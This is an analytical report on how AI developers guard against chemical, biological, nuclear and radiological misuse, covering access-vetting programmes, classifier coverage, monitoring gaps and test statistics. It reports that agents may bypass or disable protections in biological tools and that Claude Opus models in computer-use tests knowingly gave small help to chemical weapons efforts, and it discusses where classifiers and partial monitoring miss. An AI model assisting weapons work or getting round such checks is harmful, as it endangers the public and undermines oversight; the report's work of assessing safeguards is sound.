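Anthropic's first exemption process, in May 2025, was manual and was for organisations it already worked with. Anthropic checked that they were genuine, had basic security and had followed its usage policy. Those that passed could receive exemptions from particular classifiers, and Anthropic could switch the classifiers back on if it saw signs of misuse. In 2026, Anthropic told applicants for its rare-disease research grants that they too might qualify for exemptions.

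OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a separate biology model that only approved organisations can use. These organisations must be doing research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved staff in a secure environment. The programme began with American companies in April and opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, reports that OpenAI also sponsors access for vetted developers who build tools for pandemic preparedness.

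OpenAI has a lighter scheme for its ordinary models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove who they are and describe research that fits their institution's mission. They must also name someone to watch for insider threats, and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse. OpenAI says on a help page that its models can give institutions selected for its special access programme more detail on dual-use subjects, but still block anything associated with weaponisation.

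| Scheme | Who can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exemptions, from May 2025 | Organisations it has vetted by hand | Relief from particular classifiers |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | Ordinary models, for approved biology research |
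| GPT‑Rosalind | Eligible organisations worldwide | A specialised biology model |

Anthropic introduced the verification programme in the table after promising to close the gap for professional biologists. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic also announced an access programme, developed with the US government, for the advanced biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1. It expected to open enrolment soon.

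Vetting works well against the attacker in Anthropic's 2025 plan, a novice working alone, who will struggle to produce an institution, a research record and a security team. It is less reliable against a well-funded group, which may have all of these. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. A vetted laboratory can also employ someone with bad intentions, so monitoring has to continue after approval, and OpenAI's terms on insider threats probably give more protection than the application form.

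### Agents that operate biological tools

Anthropic designed its 2025 safeguards mainly for people chatting with a model. Sharma and colleagues noted that they had tested a chatbot with fixed questions, and that other uses remained an open problem. Agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using other software, have since made that problem more urgent.

Biologists use many specialised AI tools, for example to predict how a genetic change will affect an organism. Operating them takes training in both biology and computing, which used to keep most people out. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents could remove much of this barrier by choosing the right tool, preparing the data and interpreting the results. An agent can do this without making a scientific discovery.

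The Forum also worries that an agent linking several tools could help a team of experts design something the team could not have produced by hand. A developer that tests the language model and the biological tool separately might find both acceptable and miss what they can do together.

The makers of biological tools have some safeguards, such as restricting access or leaving dangerous data out of training. The Forum doubts these will be enough. It cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable protections inside a tool. Agents may also help users rebuild a restricted tool from published papers, or restore abilities that its makers filtered out.

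A developer's own monitoring has to change too. In a chat, the evidence of misuse is usually in the questions and answers. An agent might take hundreds of small steps, such as opening a database or running code, and each may look harmless alone. The Forum therefore wants developers to monitor the whole sequence of actions.

Running a chat classifier on every step of an agent's task would create many false positives. Suppose an honest scientist's agent takes 200 steps per task and the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of steps. If the errors are independent, about 10% of these tasks will have at least one false alarm. In practice, errors would probably cluster, which would lower the figure, but an agent doing biology all day would trigger more of them than the average user. A developer could reduce the disruption by pausing flagged tasks for human review instead of ending them.

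OpenAI has already had to decide how widely to share such tools. When it launched GPT‑Rosalind, it restricted the model but released a free plugin that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. The databases were already public, and the ordinary models keep their biological safeguards. But part of the difficulty of using these sources was knowing how, and the plugin makes that easier for everyone. Whether this matters depends on which tools an agent can use, because looking up a protein's structure is much less worrying than designing a new protein.

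For riskier work, the Forum suggests access restrictions, extra authorisation, detailed logs and human review, with trusted users getting access to safe and defensive uses first. It also supports screening by companies that make DNA to order, which can refuse to produce a dangerous sequence whatever software designed it. In recent tests, improved screening caught some, but not all, of the sequences that AI had rewritten or split into pieces. AI developers don't control those companies, and they can't see what an agent built on someone else's open-weight model is doing.

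## Extending the safeguards to chemical weapons

A developer with working biological safeguards already has most of the software it needs for chemical ones, but it still has to supply the chemistry. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic treats the two fields together because knowledge can speed up the development of both kinds of weapon, whereas radiological and nuclear weapons depend more on access to materials. (This also offers a reason, missing from the changelog of its policy, for its narrower focus.)

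Anthropic prioritizes pathogens that could cause a pandemic over chemical weapons. It thinks a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to cause catastrophic harm, giving others a chance to notice. This is a fair reason to rank chemical weapons second, but noticing the first attack would not protect its victims.

### What carries over from biology

| Part | What a developer can reuse | What it has to make again |
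|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | The method of generating examples, training and repair | The rules, and the examples that follow from them |
| Monitoring | Records, reviewers, searches for jailbreaks online | Descriptions of suspicious chemical work |
| Access checks | Identity and security checks | A view of what a legitimate chemist needs |
| Bug bounty | The platform, the testers and the payments | Questions and marking schemes |
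| Uplift trials | The comparison with a control group | Tasks, expert graders and the pass mark |

The threat model, a description of who might attack and how, needs the most thought. Anthropic designed its safeguards around biological projects that last for months and require dozens of questions. If a chemical project required fewer questions, the same classifier would protect less against it. In the earlier example, where an attacker has a 60% chance of getting each answer, needing four answers instead of ten would raise the chance of success from about 0.6% to about 13%.

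Ingredients are also a bigger obstacle for chemical attackers. Hersman and Nelson warn that AI can help people get around export controls and hide their tracks, so a chemical safeguard has to cover purchasing and concealment as well as science. Requests for that kind of help may contain no chemistry. The experts who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic in September 2026 found it very strong at logistics and at avoiding detection, which suggests that these abilities deserve their own tests.

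Even the threshold for an uplift trial doesn't transfer from biological to chemical weapons. In Anthropic's trial on planning a biological attack, the control group scored 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the level that would point to stronger protections. If the control group in a chemical trial scored 40%, because more of the material is in textbooks, a perfect score would be only 2.5 times as high, so no model could reach the threshold.

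Anthropic's bug bounty would be easier to extend, because Anthropic already has chemical questions from its 2025 public challenge. The bounty pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and has averaged more than 100 active testers a month since May 2025, but as of February 2026 it covered only eight questions, all of them biological.

Monitoring may offer less support than the original plan suggests. Anthropic has given less priority to reviewing conversations afterwards because it didn't find the results useful enough to act on, so review is less likely to catch what a chemical classifier misses in real time.

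Developers need people who understand the chemical industry to run the access checks. Anthropic's largest known group of exemptions, up to 10,000, belongs to a life sciences company. Since November 2025, Anthropic has approved individual employees at large organisations instead of whole organisations. A pesticide manufacturer could go through the same process, but someone would have to judge which of its staff need which answers.

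### The boundary with ordinary chemistry

The Chemical Weapons Convention includes lists of controlled chemicals, which give rule-writers a starting point that biology lacks. But the treaty also covers unlisted toxic chemicals, unless someone has them for a permitted purpose and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A classifier that relied on the lists would miss the unlisted chemicals, while one that relied on purpose would have to guess what the user intends. Toxins fall under both the chemical and the biological weapons treaties, so a developer with separate classifiers for the two areas has to decide which one covers toxins, or neither may cover them.

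The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention through declarations and inspections. It held a global conference on AI in Morocco in 2024, has funded research on using AI to support the convention, and has set up a working group of scientific advisers on AI. It has no authority over AI developers, but its specialists would be well placed to review a developer's rules or help find graders.

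Medicine has many borderline cases. Anthropic cites captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. The company's biology classifier for Fable 5 therefore includes a safety margin, a band of very likely harmless requests that it blocks anyway. A wide margin in chemistry would affect drug researchers, factory engineers and farmers, many of whom would have no reason to expect a weapons filter in their work.

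Revising its existing biology classifier took Anthropic several weeks, and a first chemical version would probably take longer.

Advice on chemical and biological risks together also tends to focus on biology. In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI, the government body that tests AI models) asked how to make chemical and biological AI models safer. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) confines its recommendations to biological models and asks the institute to prioritise pandemic-level risks. That focus is natural for a centre that specialises in health security, but a developer that takes all its advice from such experts will end up with a chemical threat model that lacks detail.

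### Biology as a stand-in for chemistry

OpenAI promises safeguards against both chemical and biological weapons, but it groups them in one category and uses its biological tests to assess the whole category. Biological weapons could do more harm than chemical ones, which is a good reason to spend the testing budget on them first.

However, greater severity doesn't mean that a biology score measures chemical ability. The inference works if a model's biological and chemical abilities rise together and reach dangerous levels at about the same time.

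Using biology results to decide when to build chemical safeguards can fail in two ways. If a model becomes dangerous in biology first, OpenAI builds the chemical safeguards early and some chemists face needless refusals. If a model becomes dangerous in chemistry first, the biology tests don't trigger the chemical safeguards, and OpenAI could release the model without the protection it needs. OpenAI began treating products as High in July 2025, and those products require chemical safeguards regardless of their chemistry scores. The second failure matters more for smaller models that score below High in biology.

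OpenAI's full-automation criterion for the Critical level covers only biological threats, so a model that could make a known chemical weapon without human help would not qualify as Critical under that criterion.

A model's abilities in chemistry and biology will probably improve together, because reading papers, planning a project and finding faults are useful in both fields. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5, the chemistry and biology experts found many of the same weaknesses, including invented citations and losing track of constraints in long sessions. Anthropic expects better prompting and supporting software to reduce some of these faults, which would presumably make the model more useful in both fields.

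Hersman and Nelson object that the technical steps differ, which supports having separate tests. But their article contains no test scores, so it doesn't show how much the abilities differ.

Anthropic's results show that scores can diverge even within virology. From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, the score on one long virology task rose from 0.77 to 0.81, while the score on the other fell from 0.91 to 0.87. These changes are small and may be noise, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also beat the generally more capable Opus 4.6 on the first task. If models can rank differently on two virology tasks, they probably can on a virology task and a chemistry task too.

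Even if scores in the two fields are highly correlated, a model can become dangerous in chemistry before biological tests show any danger. Suppose that four successive models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 in biology and 40, 60, 80 and 100 in chemistry, a perfect correlation. If the danger point is 60 in both fields, the second model is already dangerous in chemistry, but only the third reaches the danger point in biology. A developer that relied on the biological tests and produced a new model every four months would add its chemical safeguards four months late. It needs to know how far apart models reach the danger point in the two fields, and it can find out only by testing both.

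Data filtering could eliminate the link between a model's biology and chemistry scores. If a developer removes dangerous biology from the training data, the biology score should fall while the chemistry score stays about the same, so the developer would be wrong to treat the low biology score as a sign of weak chemistry.

A high biology score is therefore a good reason to turn on chemical safeguards, though a low score is weak evidence that they aren't needed. A developer could make a first comparison between the two fields with little effort, because the WMDP benchmark, a public set of multiple-choice questions from 2024, has separate biology and chemistry sections. The Johns Hopkins centre also recommends reusing ordinary performance tests as safety tests for biological models, and a developer could try the same with chemistry.

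### The chemistry results that developers publish

There is much less published evidence on chemical weapons. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* compared seven developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It listed only one trial measuring how much a model helped people, Anthropic's on biological weapons. The following month, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* had a section on all four weapon categories but reported only biological results there.

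Anthropic's February 2026 risk report summarised the company's tests of "chemical and biological weapons capabilities" in a table with five kinds of evidence, all biological. Anthropic uses such tests to decide which models get its stronger protections. At the time, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller commercial model, had refusal training but not the real-time classifiers. None of the tests in the table was designed to detect whether Haiku was unusually good at chemistry.

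Anthropic has since published some chemistry results from human testers. For Mythos 5.1, experts developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts rated it the same as Mythos 5 and comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which appears to correspond to a 3. A third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0. The biology experts gave it a median rating of 2, which means it saved an expert meaningful time.

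If those three ratings are the whole chemistry panel, its median is 3, one point above biology's. This is weak evidence that the model is better at chemistry, because one different rating could have changed the median and the experts worked on different scenarios. But it doesn't support the assumption that chemistry lags behind biology. The gap between 0 and 3 also suggests that the choice of expert matters a lot, so a developer should use a larger panel before relying on the result.

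All the automated tests in the same system card cover biology. MCNAIR has asked Anthropic to expand its human-run evaluations and to develop new tests with third parties. The case for doing so is even stronger in chemistry, where most of what Anthropic has published on its newest models is a few expert ratings.

In tests where models operated a computer, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly supported efforts to develop chemical weapons "in small ways", according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). This is evidence of willingness more than ability, since small help may give an attacker very little. It does show that refusal training that works in a chat can fail when a model acts as an agent, so chemical safeguards need testing in both settings.

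### When the classifiers came to cover chemistry

Anthropic's public descriptions don't always make clear which weapons its safeguards cover. In May 2025, *Activating ASL3 protections* described classifiers that block "a narrow class of harmful CBRN information", although the first classifiers covered only biological weapons. A reader could easily have concluded that they covered all four categories.

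By February 2026, Anthropic was saying that its classifiers targeted the uses of concern in its threat models, which included known chemical weapons. It was clearest about this in June, when the system card for Fable 5, as quoted by thezvi, referred to the model's interventions for "biology and chemistry". Anthropic also said that Fable 5 had classifiers to block misuse at the CB-1 level, which covers known chemical and biological weapons. In September, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same "chemical and biological misuse protections" as Opus 5.

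So Anthropic probably extended its classifiers to chemical weapons between May 2025 and June 2026. None of these statements includes a measured rate of blocked chemical attacks or of false positives among chemists, so they show that the classifiers cover chemical weapons but not how well they work.

OpenAI's safeguard commitment has covered both biology and chemistry since April 2025. But the first stage of the two-tier system it documented that year was a filter for biology, so a conversation only about chemistry would have to reach the second classifier some other way.

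A developer must also run the classifier everywhere people can use the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a serious gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and a setting meant for internal use had also turned off the logging.

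Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, but only 62 came from outside Anthropic's own teams and red-teaming exercises. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This result is much less reassuring about chemistry than about biology, because a search for biological content could easily miss a chemical request.

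Anthropic's reports on real misuse have a similar gap. *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) groups its cases into seven areas, including biological misuse and conventional weapons, but has no separate area for chemical misuse. The report covers only notable examples, so it may have left out attempts at chemical misuse. A separate heading would make it easier to see whether Anthropic had looked for such attempts.

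### Explosives

Some lists add explosives to the four categories, which makes the acronym CBRNE. Hersman and Nelson write that companies have committed to reducing risks across this wider range, citing the Seoul commitments. But the Seoul text doesn't list any weapon types, so a specific promise on explosives has to come from a company's own rules. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, bans help with high-yield explosives as well as the four categories.

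Explosives share some chemistry with chemical weapons, but the case for treating them as a frontier AI risk is weaker. People have long built large bombs without AI, so explosives would probably not meet OpenAI's requirement that a risk be net new. Most bombings also fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, although the 1995 Oklahoma City truck bomb, which killed 168 people, would exceed the lower threshold in OpenAI's legal document.

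Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, discuss a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make the explosive for a bombing. They use the case to question how much of a barrier unwritten laboratory skill is to biological weapons. The case is more direct evidence about chemistry, since growing a virus takes different skills. It is also a single success, and the amateurs who failed are harder to count.

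A developer should probably include explosives in its refusal training and consider them when it writes chemical rules, because this adds little work. It should measure explosives separately because legitimate questions about mining, demolition and fireworks cause their own false positives, and because a good score on explosives could hide a poor one on chemical weapons if the two were combined.

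### What an assessor should ask to see

A statement that a model has "chemical and biological" protections isn't enough to establish that chemistry is covered. An assessor should ask the developer for:

1. A chemical threat model that says who the attackers are, how long they would need the model and whether it could help them buy ingredients.
2. Chemistry scores reported apart from biology scores, with the number of expert graders and the spread of their ratings. If the developer uses biology as a proxy, it should show results for several models in both fields, including small models and any with filtered training data.
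3. Attacks on the released classifier that use chemical questions, in chats and in agent tasks. Results from a prototype or from biological questions can't replace these.
4. The false positive rate among people doing ordinary chemistry. If none of 3,000 varied, harmless chemistry conversations triggers the classifier, the true rate for that kind of conversation is probably below 0.1%.
5. A list of every model and access route with the date chemical coverage began, including contractors, cloud services and customers with exemptions.
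6. The developer's rules for toxins and explosives, with the name of the team responsible for each.

Some of this could help an attacker, so a developer may reasonably show the rules and test questions only to a vetted assessor. It could publish the dates, the number of graders and the false positive rate with much less risk.

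## Working with governments on nuclear and radiological weapons

A nuclear safeguard is harder to build than a chemical one because nuclear specialists have to keep much of what they know secret. Anthropic worked around this with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons security. The NNSA judged which conversations were worrying, and Anthropic built a classifier to match those judgments without learning the secrets behind them.

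### Why a company can't test alone

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the US government can classify work on nuclear weapons even if the person who did it never saw a secret document. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), describes how John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

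A developer that tests its own model could end up in a similar position. Staff without security clearances can't be sure that a bad answer from the model is bad. A good answer might itself be restricted, and staff might break the law by copying it into a report. Red-teaming normally depends on testers writing down the model's answers and showing them to engineers, which these rules make hard.

In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment, and it later tested the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret setting, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The company did not disclose what the pilot found, although it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

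### From secret tests to a shareable list

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the partnership had moved from measuring the risk to monitoring for it. The work went in this order:

1. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment.
2. They used what they had learned to write a list of risk indicators, which separate conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to give it to Anthropic.
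3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations in real time.
4. Starting from example prompts that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.
6. Anthropic switched the classifier on for part of its real traffic.

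The NNSA couldn't hand over classified material, and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its customers' conversations. The synthetic prompts solved both problems. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of them and that an Anthropic spokesperson gave privacy as the reason for inventing them. Anthropic found it harder to overcome the differences between the two organisations than to build the software.

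The check on the labels is useful because an official can confirm that a prompt is worrying without explaining why. But Anthropic can't know which indicators the NNSA left off the list. If an indicator was too sensitive to share, the classifier may miss conversations that the indicator would have caught. Anthropic would be unlikely to notice, because its test prompts were based on examples from the same agency.

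The NNSA could look for such gaps itself by running the finished classifier on classified prompts in the secure environment and telling Anthropic only what percentage the classifier caught. This would be more informative than another round of synthetic prompts, but Anthropic doesn't mention such a test in its description of the project.

### What the test results can support

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic did not publish the number of prompts of each kind, but about 73% must have been harmful for these percentages to be consistent.

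Since the classifier made no mistakes on harmless prompts, all its mistakes were harmful prompts that it missed. Those mistakes made up 3.8% of the whole set and 5.2% of the harmful prompts, so:

share of prompts that were harmful = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%

A set of 300 prompts would therefore have contained about 219 harmful ones and 81 harmless ones. (The published percentages fit a set of 316 exactly, with 12 misses and 85 harmless prompts, which barely changes what follows.)

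The classifier wrongly flagged none of the 81 harmless conversations in the test, but a classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of such conversations would still have about a 5% chance of getting the same result. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore rules out only false-positive rates above about 3.7%, or one harmless conversation in 27. The test was too small to support Anthropic's statement that the result suggested the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

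The detection rate is more certain because there were more harmful prompts. With about 11 misses in 219, the true miss rate for prompts like these is probably between 2.5% and 9%.

Both estimates may make the classifier look better than it is. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts to train the classifier as well as to test it. Classifiers usually do better on examples they were trained on, or similar ones, than on new ones. Even if Anthropic kept the training and test prompts separate, it repeatedly tested and refined the classifier, and each round increases the risk of fitting the classifier to the test.

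False positives matter so much because real traffic looks nothing like the test set. Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas Anthropic itself says that nuclear conversations are rare, and few of those will be about building a weapon. Suppose that people have a million conversations on nuclear subjects and 100 of them are harmful. The classifier catches 95 of those, and the number of false alarms depends on a rate that the test could not pin down:

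| False-positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 0.3% |

All four rates are compatible with a clean result on 81 prompts. In the top row, half of the conversations flagged for a reviewer are real cases. In the bottom row, the reviewer reads almost 400 conversations for each real case and will probably stop paying attention. The headline accuracy figure isn't useful here either, because a tool that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of these conversations correctly.

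A larger test would be easy to run. As with chemistry, about 3,000 varied, harmless prompts without an error would put the error rate on such prompts below 0.1%, and about 30,000 would put it below 0.01%. People without clearances could write nearly all of them, because questions about reactor coursework, medical scans and arms-control treaties contain no secrets. The NNSA would need to review only the doubtful ones.

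### The classifier on real traffic

Anthropic deployed the classifier on an unspecified percentage of traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. The classifier soon made the kind of mistake that the test had missed. It flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East, which had brought nuclear weapons back into the news.

This is consistent with the test result, because even a false-positive rate well under 3.7% would produce such cases once many people were talking about nuclear weapons. The statistical limit also applies only to conversations that resemble the test prompts. Anthropic found that real conversations often fall into grey areas that are hard to reproduce in synthetic data, and test prompts about a crisis are hard to write before it happens.

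Anthropic corrected the mistakes with a second step, called hierarchical summarization, which reviews many flagged conversations together. One conversation about a country's weapons programme may look worrying by itself, but when it appears beside many others from the same week about the same headlines, it is clear that people are discussing the news. This works well for mistakes that come in clusters, but it should help less with an isolated one, such as flagging a novelist whose odd questions nobody else is asking.

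The review also happens after the conversation. That delay is acceptable for a tool that only monitors, which is how Anthropic describes this one. If the company used the same classifier to cut off replies, as its biological classifiers do, people discussing the news would lose their answers before a review could clear them. Anthropic would need a much lower false-positive rate before making that change. It would also have to keep the review step working, and by February 2026 it was giving less priority to reviewing conversations after the fact.

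Anthropic cites an accidental blind test as evidence that the classifier catches real problems. Members of its red team, who didn't know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts during routine work, and the classifier flagged them. This is better evidence than a planned demonstration, because the testers could not have adjusted their prompts to suit the classifier. But the testers were Anthropic's own staff, and Anthropic doesn't report how many prompts they sent or whether the classifier missed any.

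Monitoring only part of the traffic protects better against people who ask for help repeatedly than against those who ask once. Suppose Anthropic checks a random 10% of conversations with a classifier. A single conversation in which someone asks for help has about a 9.5% chance of being checked and flagged. Over 30 separate conversations, the chance of at least one flag rises to about 95%, although this figure is too optimistic because it assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent. A nuclear weapons project would presumably need a lot of help over a long time, so partial monitoring is a sensible way to start, but it is a poor way to stop a single dangerous answer.

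### Whether there is a danger to guard against

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a more basic objection in a WIRED article, arguing that the work assumes nuclear abilities that models have not shown. If she is right, the red-teaming may have revealed little about what a dangerous conversation looks like, because the models could not produce dangerous information.

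Anthropic justifies the work as preparation for later models. It argues that as models become more capable, developers need to watch whether those models can give users dangerous technical knowledge. The same reasoning led the company to activate its biological safeguards before it had proof that they were necessary.

Some of the evidence supports Khlaaf. Nuclear security experts consider obtaining nuclear material a bigger obstacle than knowledge, and nobody has published a result in which a model gave significant help with a nuclear weapon. Anthropic no longer has a nuclear threshold in its voluntary policy. However, the NNSA's results, which are the most relevant to her objection, remain secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers found nothing or found something they couldn't discuss.

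The age of the tests weakens both positions. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were far less capable than the models of late 2026, so a failure to find nuclear abilities in 2024 would be weak evidence about current models. But the risk indicators also came from red-teaming in that period. A newer model that can plan for longer and use more tools might be misused in ways the list doesn't describe, so the NNSA would have to keep testing new models to keep the list up to date.

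Khlaaf's objection is weaker against the classifier than against the red-teaming. A classifier can detect someone trying to get help with a weapon even if the model couldn't provide it, and the attempt is still worth knowing about. Running one more classifier on a sample of traffic also costs fairly little. The objection therefore gives little reason not to build the classifier, though it is a strong argument against treating the classifier as evidence that Anthropic has reduced a large risk.

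The NNSA could settle much of the disagreement by publishing one sentence about each model it tests, saying whether the model provided meaningful help beyond public sources. Publishing a "no" would reveal very little. If the answer were yes, the agency might prefer to stay silent, and people would soon learn that silence meant yes. The agency would therefore probably have to publish its findings late, or about groups of models.

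### Depending on one agency

This kind of safeguard needs a government willing to cooperate, and Anthropic's relations with the US government changed abruptly in 2026. At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. The company had refused to let the military use Claude without guarantees against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In the days that followed, the Department of Energy was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", according to an NNSA spokesperson quoted in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026).

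The order affected far more than the classifier. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) lists Claude as available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 people. Not long before, Anthropic and the Department of Energy had announced a multi-year partnership on energy, biology and scientific productivity. In that announcement, Anthropic listed the nuclear classifier among its past projects with the department.

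Neither side seems to have said publicly what the review meant for the nuclear work. Some cooperation on security did continue. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (June 2026) reported that US intelligence agencies and Anthropic had used its Mythos model to search for weaknesses in government computers. But that work was about hacking and doesn't show that anyone was still testing Claude for nuclear knowledge.

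The same month, the administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and the company complied by disabling both for all customers. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary process for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. A month is short compared with the year the NNSA spent red-teaming before it helped build the classifier, but it might be long enough to repeat existing classified tests on a new model.

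If the NNSA withdrew, Anthropic could keep running the classifier because it has the indicators and the software. But it could no longer check new labels, so the classifier would slowly become out of date and no one at the company could tell. A biological safeguard is less exposed to this problem because a developer that falls out with one group of virologists can hire another.

A developer can prepare for a break in its partnership with a government by agreeing in advance on what it may keep. It should have written permission to keep using the indicators and a set of labelled prompts for testing later versions. A second partner with the right clearances, perhaps a national laboratory, would also help, although all the American laboratories that could do this work answer to the same department.

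### Whether other developers followed

Anthropic wanted the project to serve as a blueprint. It planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

As of late 2026, no other large developer appears to have said publicly that it uses the NNSA approach. This is only weak evidence that none does, because companies don't announce every classifier they run and may have good reasons not to announce this one. But the documents that might have mentioned wider use don't mention it either. In January 2026, five months after Anthropic's announcement, the Frontier Model Forum still listed shared methods for testing models on nuclear security as future work.

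In May 2026, OpenAI repeated its nuclear plans, which were for more research and talks with officials. These plans also fall short of a classifier that an agency has checked.

OpenAI has some of what it would need, in that it has staff with security clearances and a working relationship with the US National Laboratories. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* describes an agreement to give about 15,000 scientists access to OpenAI's models. Some of their work aims to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials, and OpenAI researchers with clearances were to review selected uses and advise on safety. But the agreement was about helping government scientists use the models, which is a different task from stopping other customers from misusing them.

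Other developers probably could not adopt this approach easily. Within a few months, another developer could copy the method of writing indicators, generating prompts and checking labels. But it would still need the NNSA's agreement and time, and it would have to test the classifier on its own traffic, because its customers may ask different questions. If the NNSA had to do this separately for ten companies, its few specialists would limit how quickly the work could be done. A common set of indicators and test prompts would avoid most of the repetition, and the Forum seems the natural place to keep one.

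Sharing information about nuclear and radiological threats also carries risks. The Frontier Model Forum has a programme on these threats, and its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* warns that publications on the subject can spread dangerous information or draw attention to it. The Forum will publish its material only after experts have reviewed it. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders may never learn how many companies have adopted a nuclear safeguard or how well it works.

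### Radiological weapons

None of this work was clearly about radiological weapons. When the red-teaming became public, an NNSA official spoke of testing for both nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic reported its classifier's results only for nuclear weapons queries. It designed the risk indicators to treat discussions of nuclear medicine as benign. Some radioactive materials that could be misused have medical uses, so a classifier trained this way might miss a worrying radiological conversation because it sounds medical. Anthropic could check for this with a modest set of additional test prompts.

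Getting material is the main obstacle for a radiological attacker, as it is for a nuclear one, but radiological material is easier to get. Security experts follow what the Frontier Model Forum calls a graded approach, which gives the strictest protection to the most sensitive targets, such as weapons-usable material, and less protection to less dangerous ones. Radioactive sources in hospitals and industry can't have the same protection as a store of plutonium.

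A classifier that looks only for physics would miss help with obtaining material, which may add more risk. Suppose that an attacker without a model has an 80% chance of knowing enough, because the science is public, and a 5% chance of getting the material, so the overall chance of success is 4%. A model that raises the chance of knowing enough to 90% brings success to 4.5%, while a model that instead raises the chance of getting the material to 10% brings it to 8%. With these invented numbers, help with obtaining material adds eight times as much risk as help with the science.

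Experts at the Forum's workshops named three AI abilities that might weaken security at nuclear sites: combining scattered public information to find weak points, planning complex attacks, and deceiving or manipulating staff. All three are hard to block because models also use them for ordinary work. A filter for nuclear topics would block questions from many students and engineers but miss a deceptive email that never mentions radiation.

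Governments and site operators can do more about some of these problems than a model developer can. The civilian nuclear industry has long published a lot about its operations, which mattered less when people had to request documents and piece them together by hand. The Forum suggests that operators reconsider what they make public now that a model can piece it together. Developers could also remove certain information from their models or flag particular terms, but a site that stops publishing a sensitive detail protects it from every future model, including those of companies with no safeguards.

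Very little testing of models for radiological misuse is public. The clearest example is still the 2024 exercise in which nine specialists questioned o1 for OpenAI. A senior member of the company's national security team recruited the specialists and screened them for relevant experience in industry and government, and they studied the company's risk levels before they began. The exercise covered nuclear and radiological weapons together, so it gives no separate result for radiological ones. Anthropic has published no comparable radiological results alongside its classifier.

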